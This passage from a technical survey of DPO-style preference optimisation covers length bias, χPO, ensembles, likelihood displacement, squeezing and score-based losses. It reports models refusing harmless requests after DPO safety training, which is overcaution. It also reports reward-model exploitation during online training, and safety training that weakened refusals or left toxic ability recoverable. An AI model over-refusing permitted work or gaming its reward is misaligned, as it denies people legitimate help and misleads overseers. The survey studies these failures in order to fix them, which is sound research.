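| Gemma 2 9B, Sun's method | 104% | 73.8% | 78.2% |

DPO has a higher raw win rate than SimPO for both models, but a lower one after correcting for length. On Llama, the correction also cuts the gain of Sun's method over DPO from 8.1 points to 4.5. Length is the easiest scoring bias to measure, but not the only one. A later section describes how image models exploit the reward models that score them.

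### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Two methods come with proofs that they limit over-optimisation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak on answers that the data barely cover. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.1. Their ratio z is 100, so the answer adds 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 to the KL divergence. A chi-squared penalty uses the ratio instead of its logarithm, so the same answer adds 0.1 × 100 = 10.

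Their method, χPO, uses both penalties together. For a penalty of the form β · E[f(z)], averaged over the reference model's answers, the optimal policy satisfies

r = β · f′(z) + a constant for the prompt

The KL divergence corresponds to f(z) = z · log z, whose derivative is log z + 1. The constants cancel within each pair, leaving the DPO loss. Adding the chi-squared term ½(z − 1)² changes the derivative to z + log z. The new loss is DPO's loss with each log-ratio log z replaced by z + log z, plus a clip that limits the margin. The KL term is still needed because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy could give some answers zero probability, and the formula would no longer hold.

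The change matters most for answers that the policy has made much more likely. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most 1 + R/β, whereas under KL alone the factor can approach e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

χPO's shortfall in reward relative to any policy π* is guaranteed to be at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average of π*/π_ref over π*'s own answers. The data need to cover only π* well, whereas Song and colleagues showed that DPO's guarantee depends on coverage of every possible policy. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised loss to DPO, another popular remedy, does not achieve χPO's guarantee without a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

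The theorem requires that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, that the policy can express the optimum, and that the implicit rewards have a limited range. The best β depends on C, which is not known in advance. χPO doesn't break the tie in the example with two contradictory labels, since its loss still depends only on the answers in the dataset. The limited range of implicit rewards rules out extreme solutions such as (0, 0, 1), but in practice the program clips only the margins of the training pairs. Clipping will often matter for long texts, because a log-ratio of 10 over a whole answer makes z about 22,000.

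### An ensemble for data from other models

UltraFeedback and many other datasets contain answers from models other than the one in training, which breaks the first of those conditions. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for this case. It divides the preference pairs into subsets and trains a separate ensemble member (a set of add-on layers) on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. After a correction that puts the members on the same scale, the combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any member assigns it. For example, an answer to which three members give probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02 counts as 0.02, while one with 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 counts as 0.18. The combined policy therefore prefers the second answer, on which the members agree.

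A program can sample from this policy without computing the probability of every answer. It draws an answer from one member and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest value any member gives that answer, divided by the value from the member that drew it. Ignoring the scale correction, it would keep an answer drawn from the first member in the example above only about 7% of the time (0.02/0.30). It repeats this until it keeps an answer, which takes longer when the members disagree. For their main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster version that combines the members' probabilities one token at a time.

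PEPO's guarantee also depends on coverage of a single policy, and it does not require knowing which model wrote the data. But it applies only to the tabular case, in which every answer to every prompt has its own parameter, and the bound grows with the number of possible answers. That number is extremely large for a language model, so the support for using PEPO on language models comes from experiments.

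With two or three members, depending on the model, PEPO's win rate levelled off, while DPO's fell. At each method's best checkpoint, PEPO beat the initial Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised loss. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member had less data. The members share one base model, so PEPO needs little extra memory, but generation is slower than with DPO. PEPO also does not produce a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

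### Cautious DPO before online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that training with a higher β led to more reward exploitation in later reinforcement learning, even though a high β keeps the model close to familiar answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback with β at 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, and then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models. Their measure of exploitation adds up the periods in which the reward score, relative to its starting value, was ahead of the model's accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems. It rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

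The evidence is weak. It covers only three values of β, and three results would fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The online stage used a penalty that also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their DPO training. The measure is also unstable, because dividing by a starting value near zero can produce enormous numbers. In one run the gap reached about −3 million. The gap was negative for most of the training, so the reward score was usually behind accuracy, which is the reverse of exploitation.

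Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's answers less varied and therefore easier to push towards the reward models' errors. But the three DPO models had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are), at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the paper's appendix also ends with entropy rising with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. The study supports testing several DPO checkpoints in the online stage instead of assuming the most cautious one is safest, but it does not support lowering β.

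### What to log and when to stop

Save checkpoints after about 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the first pass, and at the end of any later pass. At each one, have the policy answer the same held-out prompts and record:

- the win rate against the SFT model's answers, corrected for length
- the KL divergence, estimated by averaging log π − log π_ref over the new answers, both in total and per token
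- the average answer length, next to that of the preferred answers in the training data
- the average h on held-out pairs, which can be compared between runs with different β

Ranking accuracy and the loss still help catch broken runs. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that the preferred and rejected answers are swapped. A loss that stays near 0.693 could mean that the policy isn't learning or that β is very small, and h can be used to tell these two cases apart.

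A practical stopping rule is to end training when the win rate has fallen at two checkpoints in a row while KL keeps rising, and to keep the best earlier checkpoint. With 256 prompts, differences of a few points may be noise, while 1,000 prompts reduce the margin of error to about 3 points. If two checkpoints are too close to separate, the one with the lower KL is the better choice. If the earliest checkpoint is the best, the run should be repeated with a higher β or a lower learning rate. If quality is still improving at the end, it is better to train for longer before changing β. The chosen checkpoint should be tested on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

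## Falling probability of preferred answers and its effect on safety training

DPO's loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to write the answers people preferred. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers in a pair a log-probability of −41. The policy starts from the same values, so the loss starts at 0.693. After training, the policy's log-probabilities are −51 for the preferred answer and −71 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−10) = −1 and 0.1 × (−30) = −3, so the margin is 2 and the loss has fallen to 0.127. But the preferred answer's log-probability has dropped by 10, which makes the policy about 22,000 times less likely to write it. Log-probabilities of −31 and −51 would give the same loss.

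In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the name "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. Other answers gain the lost probability, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. The consequences depend on whether those answers are better or worse.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier explanations for the fall were limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested a much simpler case, with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompts came from a dataset of statements that a model must agree or disagree with. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO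 and at its lowest point during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
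| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could therefore make it say "Yes". The results were similar without the SFT stage, and with IPO instead of DPO.

The cause is in the model's last layer. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. It also has a list of numbers W_z for each token z in its vocabulary, and the token's logit is the inner product W_z · h. The difference in log-probability between the preferred token w and the rejected token l is (W_w − W_l) · h, so a gradient step on h to increase this difference moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes the logit of every other token z in proportion to W_z · (W_w − W_l).

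Suppose the lists have only two numbers: (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". The direction W_w − W_l is (1, 1), and one step of that size changes the three logits by −1, −3 and +3. If "No" started at 85%, "Never" at 10% and "Yes" at 5%, they end at 24%, 0.4% and 76%. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, but at β = 0.1 this lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.598, so training continues in the same direction.

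"No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so subtracting one word's list from the other's removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a word with an unrelated or opposite meaning. This analysis covers one small step at a time and treats h as directly adjustable, but real training changes h through all the layers beneath it.

### Finding the pairs that cause the fall

For longer answers, a more general calculation shows when the preferred answer loses probability. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO update moves the parameters along s_w − s_l. As Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show, the preferred answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to

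s_w · (s_w − s_l) = ‖s_w‖² − s_w · s_l

The first term is the benefit of training on the preferred answer, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability. If the two gradients are similar enough, the side effect is larger than the benefit and the preferred answer's probability falls.

Computing these gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure with the same form, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

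CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is the dot product of H_w and H_l minus the dot product of H_w with itself, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. If H_w = (3, 1), a similar rejected answer with H_l = (4, 1) scores 13 − 10 = 3, while a dissimilar one with H_l = (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. In the full theorem, each product of two embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets all these coefficients to 1 because they were mostly positive in practice. Computing it takes only one forward pass through the data.

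To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On all three models, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much log-probability their preferred answers lost. Preferred answers in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the fall.

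The score also depends on the length of the answers. In Llama 3 8B, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues filtered data using a length-normalised version, which replaces the sums with averages.

### The refusal experiment

The most worrying result came from training models to refuse harmful requests. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers per prompt. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both or neither were refusals, a small ranking model chose between them.

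Both starting models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness over refusal.

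This closely resembles the "No" and "Never" example. When both answers in a pair are refusals, training teaches the model to favour one wording over the other rather than to refuse, and can lower the probability of refusing at all. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals had higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less. Training on refusals and non-refusals written by a varied set of other models caused no displacement either, so filtering isn't always necessary.

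It may be possible to identify many of these pairs from labels alone, without computing embeddings. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, dropping such pairs made the model much safer but less helpful. Razin and colleagues did not test whether CHES filtering improves general-purpose training.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give another account of where the lost probability goes. They describe a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely answer moves probability from almost every other answer to the one that was already most likely. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on other models' answers can make even the desired outputs less likely.

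The effect follows from the softmax. When training lowers one token's log-probability, the gradient lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows one step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of a token whose probability is already 0.1%.

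| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60.0% | +0.600 | 68.9% |
| Second | 25.0% | +0.250 | 20.2% |
| Third | 14.9% | +0.149 | 10.9% |
| Rejected | 0.1% | −0.999 | 0.02% |

The most likely token gained 8.9 percentage points, nearly all of it from the two tokens that were neither the most likely nor the rejected one. The rejected token contributed less than 0.1 of a point. If the second token had been rejected instead, it would have supplied 87% of the top token's gain. Pushing down an answer therefore works roughly as intended when the model might plausibly write that answer, but mostly sharpens the distribution when the model would almost never write it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces this behaviour in multiclass logistic regression, so it is not specific to language models.

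In DPO, the gradient that raises the preferred answer's probability can offset this sharpening. When the preceding text is the same for both answers, the two gradients cancel for every token except the two being compared. Once the answers diverge, the preceding text differs, so nothing offsets the gradient that lowers the probability of the rejected answer's later tokens. Because both answers share the model's parameters, the sharpening can spread to the preferred answer. If the preferred answer's next token isn't the policy's most likely token at that point, its probability then falls.

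This also suggests why on-policy data can help, since its rejected answers are ones the model is reasonably likely to write. DPO's weight offers little protection because it depends on the margin and not on how unlikely the rejected answer has become. At β = 0.1, a pair can keep changing the model long after the rejected answer's probability is close to zero. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, likewise attributes the problem to "easy" rejected answers, whose gradient stays too large even when the loss is small.

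Squeezing can't explain the single-token results, though. The preferred token was the most likely one at the start, with a probability of up to 99%, so squeezing alone should have made it more likely. Those cases require the explanation based on embeddings. For long answers written by other models, both mechanisms could contribute, and no experiment has separated their effects.

### When the decline is harmless

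Some decline is what theory would predict. The argument, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, starts from the average log-ratio over the reference model's own answers:

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Averaged over answers sampled from the reference model, the change in log-probability during training is the negative of a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can't rise above zero, and any change to the policy from the reference model lowers it. If SFT has taught the reference model to write answers like the preferred ones, the preferred answers behave like samples from that model, so their average log-probability must fall too.

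*MaPPO* calls the fall inevitable, but that holds only if the preferred answers are distributed like the reference model's. In the three-answer example from the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's answers by 0.25. If people compare random pairs of those answers, however, the average change for the preferred ones is almost zero, because the best answer makes up a larger share of the preferred answers than of the reference model's answers. The argument shows that a fall doesn't prove a fault, but it doesn't justify every fall, however large.

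A large fall can also come from very few tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how DPO changed the log-probability that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave each token in answers from UltraFeedback. Most changes lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer typically lost about 10. One such token makes the whole answer 22,000 times less likely, as in the opening example, even if the other 199 tokens don't change. Im and colleagues argue that this explains how a model can write better answers while its preferred training answers become less likely.

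That is plausible, but a single token can also turn a refusal into compliance. Nor does the size of the fall show whether probability has moved to an answer with a different meaning. In the single-token experiments, the probability of Llama's "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 and went to other spellings of the same word, while Gemma's "No" lost only 0.21 but some of that went to "yes".

The only reliable check is to look at what replaced the preferred answers. Before training, developers can set aside a few hundred prompts from the training data and some new ones, and sample several answers to each. They can then sample again at every checkpoint and compare the share of answers with the property the data were meant to teach, such as refusing, reaching the correct result or following a format. If the preferred answers' log-probability falls but this share holds steady or rises, the displacement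 is probably harmless. If the share falls, the pairs with the highest CHES scores are the first ones to inspect. Before training on a safety dataset, it is also worth counting the pairs in which both answers are refusals.

### Remedies that hold up the preferred answer

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised loss on the preferred answer, −λ · log π(y_w | x). In the opening example, the DPO loss fell by 0.57, while this term would have risen by 10λ. Any λ above 0.057 would therefore have increased the total loss, and training would not have moved in that direction. However, the model must then imitate the preferred answers even if its own are better.

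DPO-Positive, the method listed as DPOP in Li's comparison, penalises the policy only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability:

−log σ(βh − βλ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_w | x)))

As before, h is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. In the opening example, h is 20 and the shortfall is 10. At λ = 5 the expression in brackets is 2 − 5 = −3, so the loss is 3.05 instead of 0.127.

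Im and colleagues propose a third approach, which preserves the pair's total probability. Let p_w and p_l be the two answers' geometric mean probabilities per token under the policy, and q_w and q_l the same under the reference model. Their method, N-DPO, adds

λ · (log((p_w + p_l) / (q_w + q_l)))²

to a length-normalised DPO loss. If the reference values are 0.6 and 0.5, moving to 0.7 and 0.4 costs nothing, because the total is still 1.1. Moving to 0.5 and 0.3 costs 0.10λ. The rejected answer can therefore fall freely only if the preferred one rises to match.

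They trained several models on UltraFeedback with all three remedies. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the change in the average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | Llama 3.1 8B, other tests | Mistral 7B, win rate | Mistral 7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.8% | – | 18.2% | – |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.25 | 23.7% | −2.80 |
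| DPO with supervised loss | 4.1% | +0.53 | 20.1% | +3.88 |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9% | +1.38 | 18.2% | +0.81 |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.04 | 25.5% | −0.98 |

DPO-Positive protected general knowledge but left the models no better at open-ended answers than before training. The supervised loss did badly on Llama, perhaps because the answers in UltraFeedback are worse than Llama's own. N-DPO had the best win rate on both models. Its length normalisation may explain part of that, although a version without the penalty did worse. The same penalty was less dependable with SimPO. Adding it to SimPO slightly lowered Llama's win rate, and lowered the score of a weaker model, OLMo 7B, by 4.1 points on the other tests.

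### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, attribute the fall to the KL penalty. In the notation used for χPO, where z is the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, that penalty corresponds to f(z) = z · log z. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty applies only to answers in the dataset and all others can gain probability without penalty. The penalty for each answer in the dataset is lowest where f is smallest, at z = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, the optimal policy cuts every answer in the dataset to 37% of its reference probability or less.

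They therefore look for a function whose minimum is at z = 1 or above, and choose f(z) = ½(log z)². The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces each log-ratio log z in the DPO loss with (log z) / z. This is like giving each answer its own β, equal to β/z, which grows as the answer becomes less likely. SquaredPO also stops training on a pair much earlier than DPO does. At β = 0.1, if the preferred answer's log-probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls by 4, the margin is 22, compared with 0.4 under DPO, and the updates have practically stopped.

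Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and compared its summaries with those of the untrained model.

| Passes through the data | DPO, win rate | χPO, win rate | SquaredPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

With DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.2% did, and the drops in probability were smaller. But SquaredPO hardly improved on the untrained model, with a win rate of 51%. It avoided DPO's decline partly by changing the policy less. The test also put DPO at a disadvantage over four passes, because β was only 0.01. The condition on f is necessary to prevent displacement in the modified problem, but Pipano and colleagues have not proved that it is sufficient.

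### Controlling the two answers separately

DPO gives the preferred and rejected answers the same weight in each update. Chen, Wu and colleagues let the weights differ. Call them d_w and d_l, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients s_w and s_l, which was usually positive in their tests. To first order, an update raises the preferred answer's probability or leaves it unchanged, without raising the rejected one's, if

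ρ · ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖

Suppose the rejected answer's gradient is twice as long as the preferred one's, and the cosine similarity between them, ρ, is 0.8. To make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, the ratio of the preferred gradient's weight to the rejected gradient's must be between 1.6 and 2.5. Both answers become less likely if the ratio is below this range, and more likely if it is above. DPO's ratio is always 1, so in this example it makes both less likely.

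Their method, reward calibration, sets the ratio to ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖, which is in the middle of the range and equals 2 in this example. It estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer alone and smooths them over recent updates. This adds little training time, and a run with Mistral 7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11. The guarantee covers only the effect of a pair's update on its own answers, so updates on other pairs can still lower the probability of its preferred answer.

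The largest improvement, for Mistral 7B, is misleading. Calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated run had clearly failed, scoring 22.7% on a science test where most questions have four options, which is close to chance. SimPO also reached 36.4 without calibration. For Qwen 2.5 7B, where ordinary DPO worked, calibration raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3. Chen and colleagues describe the method as a stabiliser for weak runs, which fits these results.

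Other remedies act on the rejected answer or on the optimiser. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push against a rejected answer once it has become very unlikely, which addresses squeezing directly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to rapid growth along directions where the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimiser that avoids them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the squeezing analysis, recommends SFT on both answers first, so that the rejected one isn't so unlikely when DPO begins. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the similar pairs that CHES would discard. They make small random changes to the model, check whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, and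 combine the results into an update.

No study compares all these methods on the same models and data. For a safety dataset, removing pairs of the same type is the easiest first step. For general data, N-DPO has the best evidence of improving answers as well as limiting displacement, but only from a single study.

### Inside a model after DPO safety training

Even when safety training succeeds, it may leave the ability to produce harmful text in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text. They identified vectors in its feed-forward layers that promote toxic words when active. DPO barely changed these vectors, but small changes elsewhere in the model shifted the hidden embeddings so that they activated the vectors less often. When the researchers made a few of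 the vectors easier to activate, the toxic output returned.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) later corrected part of this account. They studied four models and found that lower activation of toxic neurons explained at most about a quarter of the reduction in toxicity. Most of it came from small shifts spread over many other neurons. This changes the explanation of how the bypass works, but it doesn't suggest that DPO erased what the model had learnt. Both studies concern toxic language, and a model's ability to give dangerous instructions could be stored differently.

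Safety training can also affect answers to harmless requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. The second column gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the models answered unsafely. The third gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from another test, OR-Bench, that the models refused. An AI judge scored helpfulness on general instructions from 1 to 5.

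| Training | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.3% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.1% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 29.9% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 10.1% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

SafeDPO is a version of DPO that uses labels showing whether each answer is safe. After DPO training, Mistral 12B refused a benign request for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, wrongly stating that such a program would be illegal.

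Here DPO made models refuse far too much, while in Razin and colleagues' experiment it made them refuse too little. The preferred answers lost probability in both cases, and the results probably differed because of the training data. Pairs of safe and unsafe answers push the model away from complying, whereas pairs of two refusals push it away from one form of refusal. Displacement can therefore make a model refuse too much or too little, and a safety test that contains only harmful requests would miss refusals of harmless ones.

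Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, combines two losses:

−log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) + τ) + β · Σ log cosh(½ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))

where the sum covers both answers. The first part fades once the policy itself, and not just its margin over the reference model, favours the safe answer. This limits training on pairs that are already in the right order. The second part penalises each answer for moving away from its reference probability in either direction. With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the change in the opening example would raise the total loss from 0.31 to 1.86, so training would not be rewarded for it. When they trained Gemma 2, the preferred answers lost much more probability with DPO than with Suan.

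Cherednichenko and Klypa link excessive refusal to displacement, but Suan changes both the weighting of the pairs and the penalty, so the results can't show which change reduced the refusals. They also tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, so a milder DPO run might have refused fewer harmless requests. They did not test whether deliberate attempts to get round the training would bring the unsafe answers back, though the toxicity studies give reason to expect this.

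## Training on scores and graded feedback

A preference pair records which answer won but not by how much. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and one pair scores 9 and 8.9 while another scores 9 and 2. DPO treats the pairs identically: both start with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, and in both the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. In the first pair, training can therefore lower the probability of an answer almost as good as the winner.

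If many people compared each pair of responses, their votes would reflect the size of the gap between the scores. If the scores are treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, a response scored 9 would beat one scored 8.9 in 52.5% of comparisons and one scored 2 in 99.9%. But a label derived from scores always marks the higher-scored response as preferred, so collecting more of these labels would not reveal the size of the gap.

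### Offsets that grow with the score gap

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell keep DPO's loss but subtract an amount that depends on the scores. Their method, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, call ODPO, minimises

−log σ(margin − Δ), where Δ = α · f(score gap)

The function f rises with the gap, and setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. SimPO's γ is also an offset, but it is the same for every pair.

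The justification for ODPO starts from a known property of the Bradley-Terry model. If random Gumbel noise is added to each answer's reward and the answer with the higher total wins, the preferred answer wins with probability σ(margin). It wins by more than Δ with probability σ(margin − Δ), which is the probability ODPO maximises.

In the main experiments, f is the logarithm and α is 1. At the start of training, a pair with a score gap of g has weight g / (1 + g), which is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.88 for a gap of 7. When the gap is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the pair gets less weight than it would under DPO. But the weight never reaches zero, so the offset does not limit how far the margin can grow.

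Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a classifier's scores. Among the runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and KL divergence, all of those trained on 5,000 or 10,000 pairs used ODPO, as did two thirds of those trained on 7,500. Positive reviews scored at least 1.5 and negative ones at most 0.5, so the offset was positive only when the two reviews in a pair had opposite sentiments, and it was never more than 0.69. Some of the gain may come from giving less weight to pairs with the same sentiment, which a filter could also do.

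With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut a 2.7-billion-parameter model's toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely changed it. The gap narrowed at 10,000 pairs. The results were less clear on Reddit summaries, which people had rated on a seven-point scale. ODPO beat DPO in 48% to 62% of direct comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so its margin of error is about 10 points.

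### Soft labels and regression

A soft label is the probability p that the first answer is better. The loss is the same as in conservative DPO, except that each pair has its own error rate, 1 − p. Training therefore stops widening the margin when it reaches log(p / (1 − p)). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that assigns p values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four strengths of preference, which gives target margins of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. When scores are available, p can instead be σ(score gap), which makes the target margin equal to the score gap.

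Regression aims for that target directly. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, minimise

(margin − (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))²

As in DPO's derivation, Z(x) cancels within a pair, so the margin of the optimal policy equals the difference in rewards. REBEL fits the policy to that equation without assuming anything about how people choose.

The table shows how strongly each loss widens (positive values) or narrows (negative values) the margin in the two opening pairs.

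| Loss | 9 against 8.9, margin 0 | 9 against 2, margin 0 | 9 against 8.9, margin 2 | 9 against 2, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ODPO, logarithmic offset | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Soft label, p = σ(gap) | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Regression | 0.2 | 14 | −3.8 | 10 |

When both pairs have a margin of 2, DPO still widens both margins. Regression narrows the first, whose target is 0.1, and widens the second, whose target is 7. Soft labels have the same two targets, but the gradient of their loss with respect to the margin never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

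Raw scores can make these targets extreme. At β = 0.1, a margin of 7 requires a difference of 70 between the answers' log-ratios, so the odds of the better answer over the worse one must rise by a factor of about 10³⁰. Dividing the scores by 10 reduces the difference to 7 and the factor to about 1,100. Rescaling the scores has the same effect on the target as changing β, so a β tuned for one reward model may not suit another.

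REBEL is designed for repeated rounds of training. In each round, the current policy generates at least one answer in every pair, a reward function scores both, and the previous round's policy serves as the reference model. If every round reached the exact optimum for the same reward, three rounds at β = 0.3 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, so extra rounds allow the policy to move further from the original model. Gao, Chang and colleagues report that REBEL produced better Reddit summaries than PPO or DPO, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. But REBEL was trained on newly generated answers and DPO on fixed pairs, so this result does not isolate the effect of using scores.

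NVIDIA developed a similar method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), for its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model. A reward model had ranked most of the preference data, so the score gaps between answers were already available. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), DPO kept widening the margin between chosen and rejected answers, which led to overfitting and made the model "unlearn" rejected answers that were good. The team used both methods, finishing with three rounds of RPO.

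*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) defines RPO as minimising any chosen distance between the margin and the reward model's score gap. Squared distance gives REBEL's loss with a fixed reference model. If the distance is the KL divergence between the preference probabilities implied by the margin and the score gap, the result is the soft-label loss plus a constant.

### When there is only one answer

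Reward models, program tests and users often score an answer on its own. With no second answer to subtract, Z(x) remains in the formula:

β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

Leaving out log Z gives impossible targets. In the three-answer example from the derivation of DPO, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and β = 1, the target probabilities would be 1.36, 0.30 and 0.07, which add up to 1.73. Subtracting log Z = 0.55 from each log-ratio makes the probabilities add up to 1.

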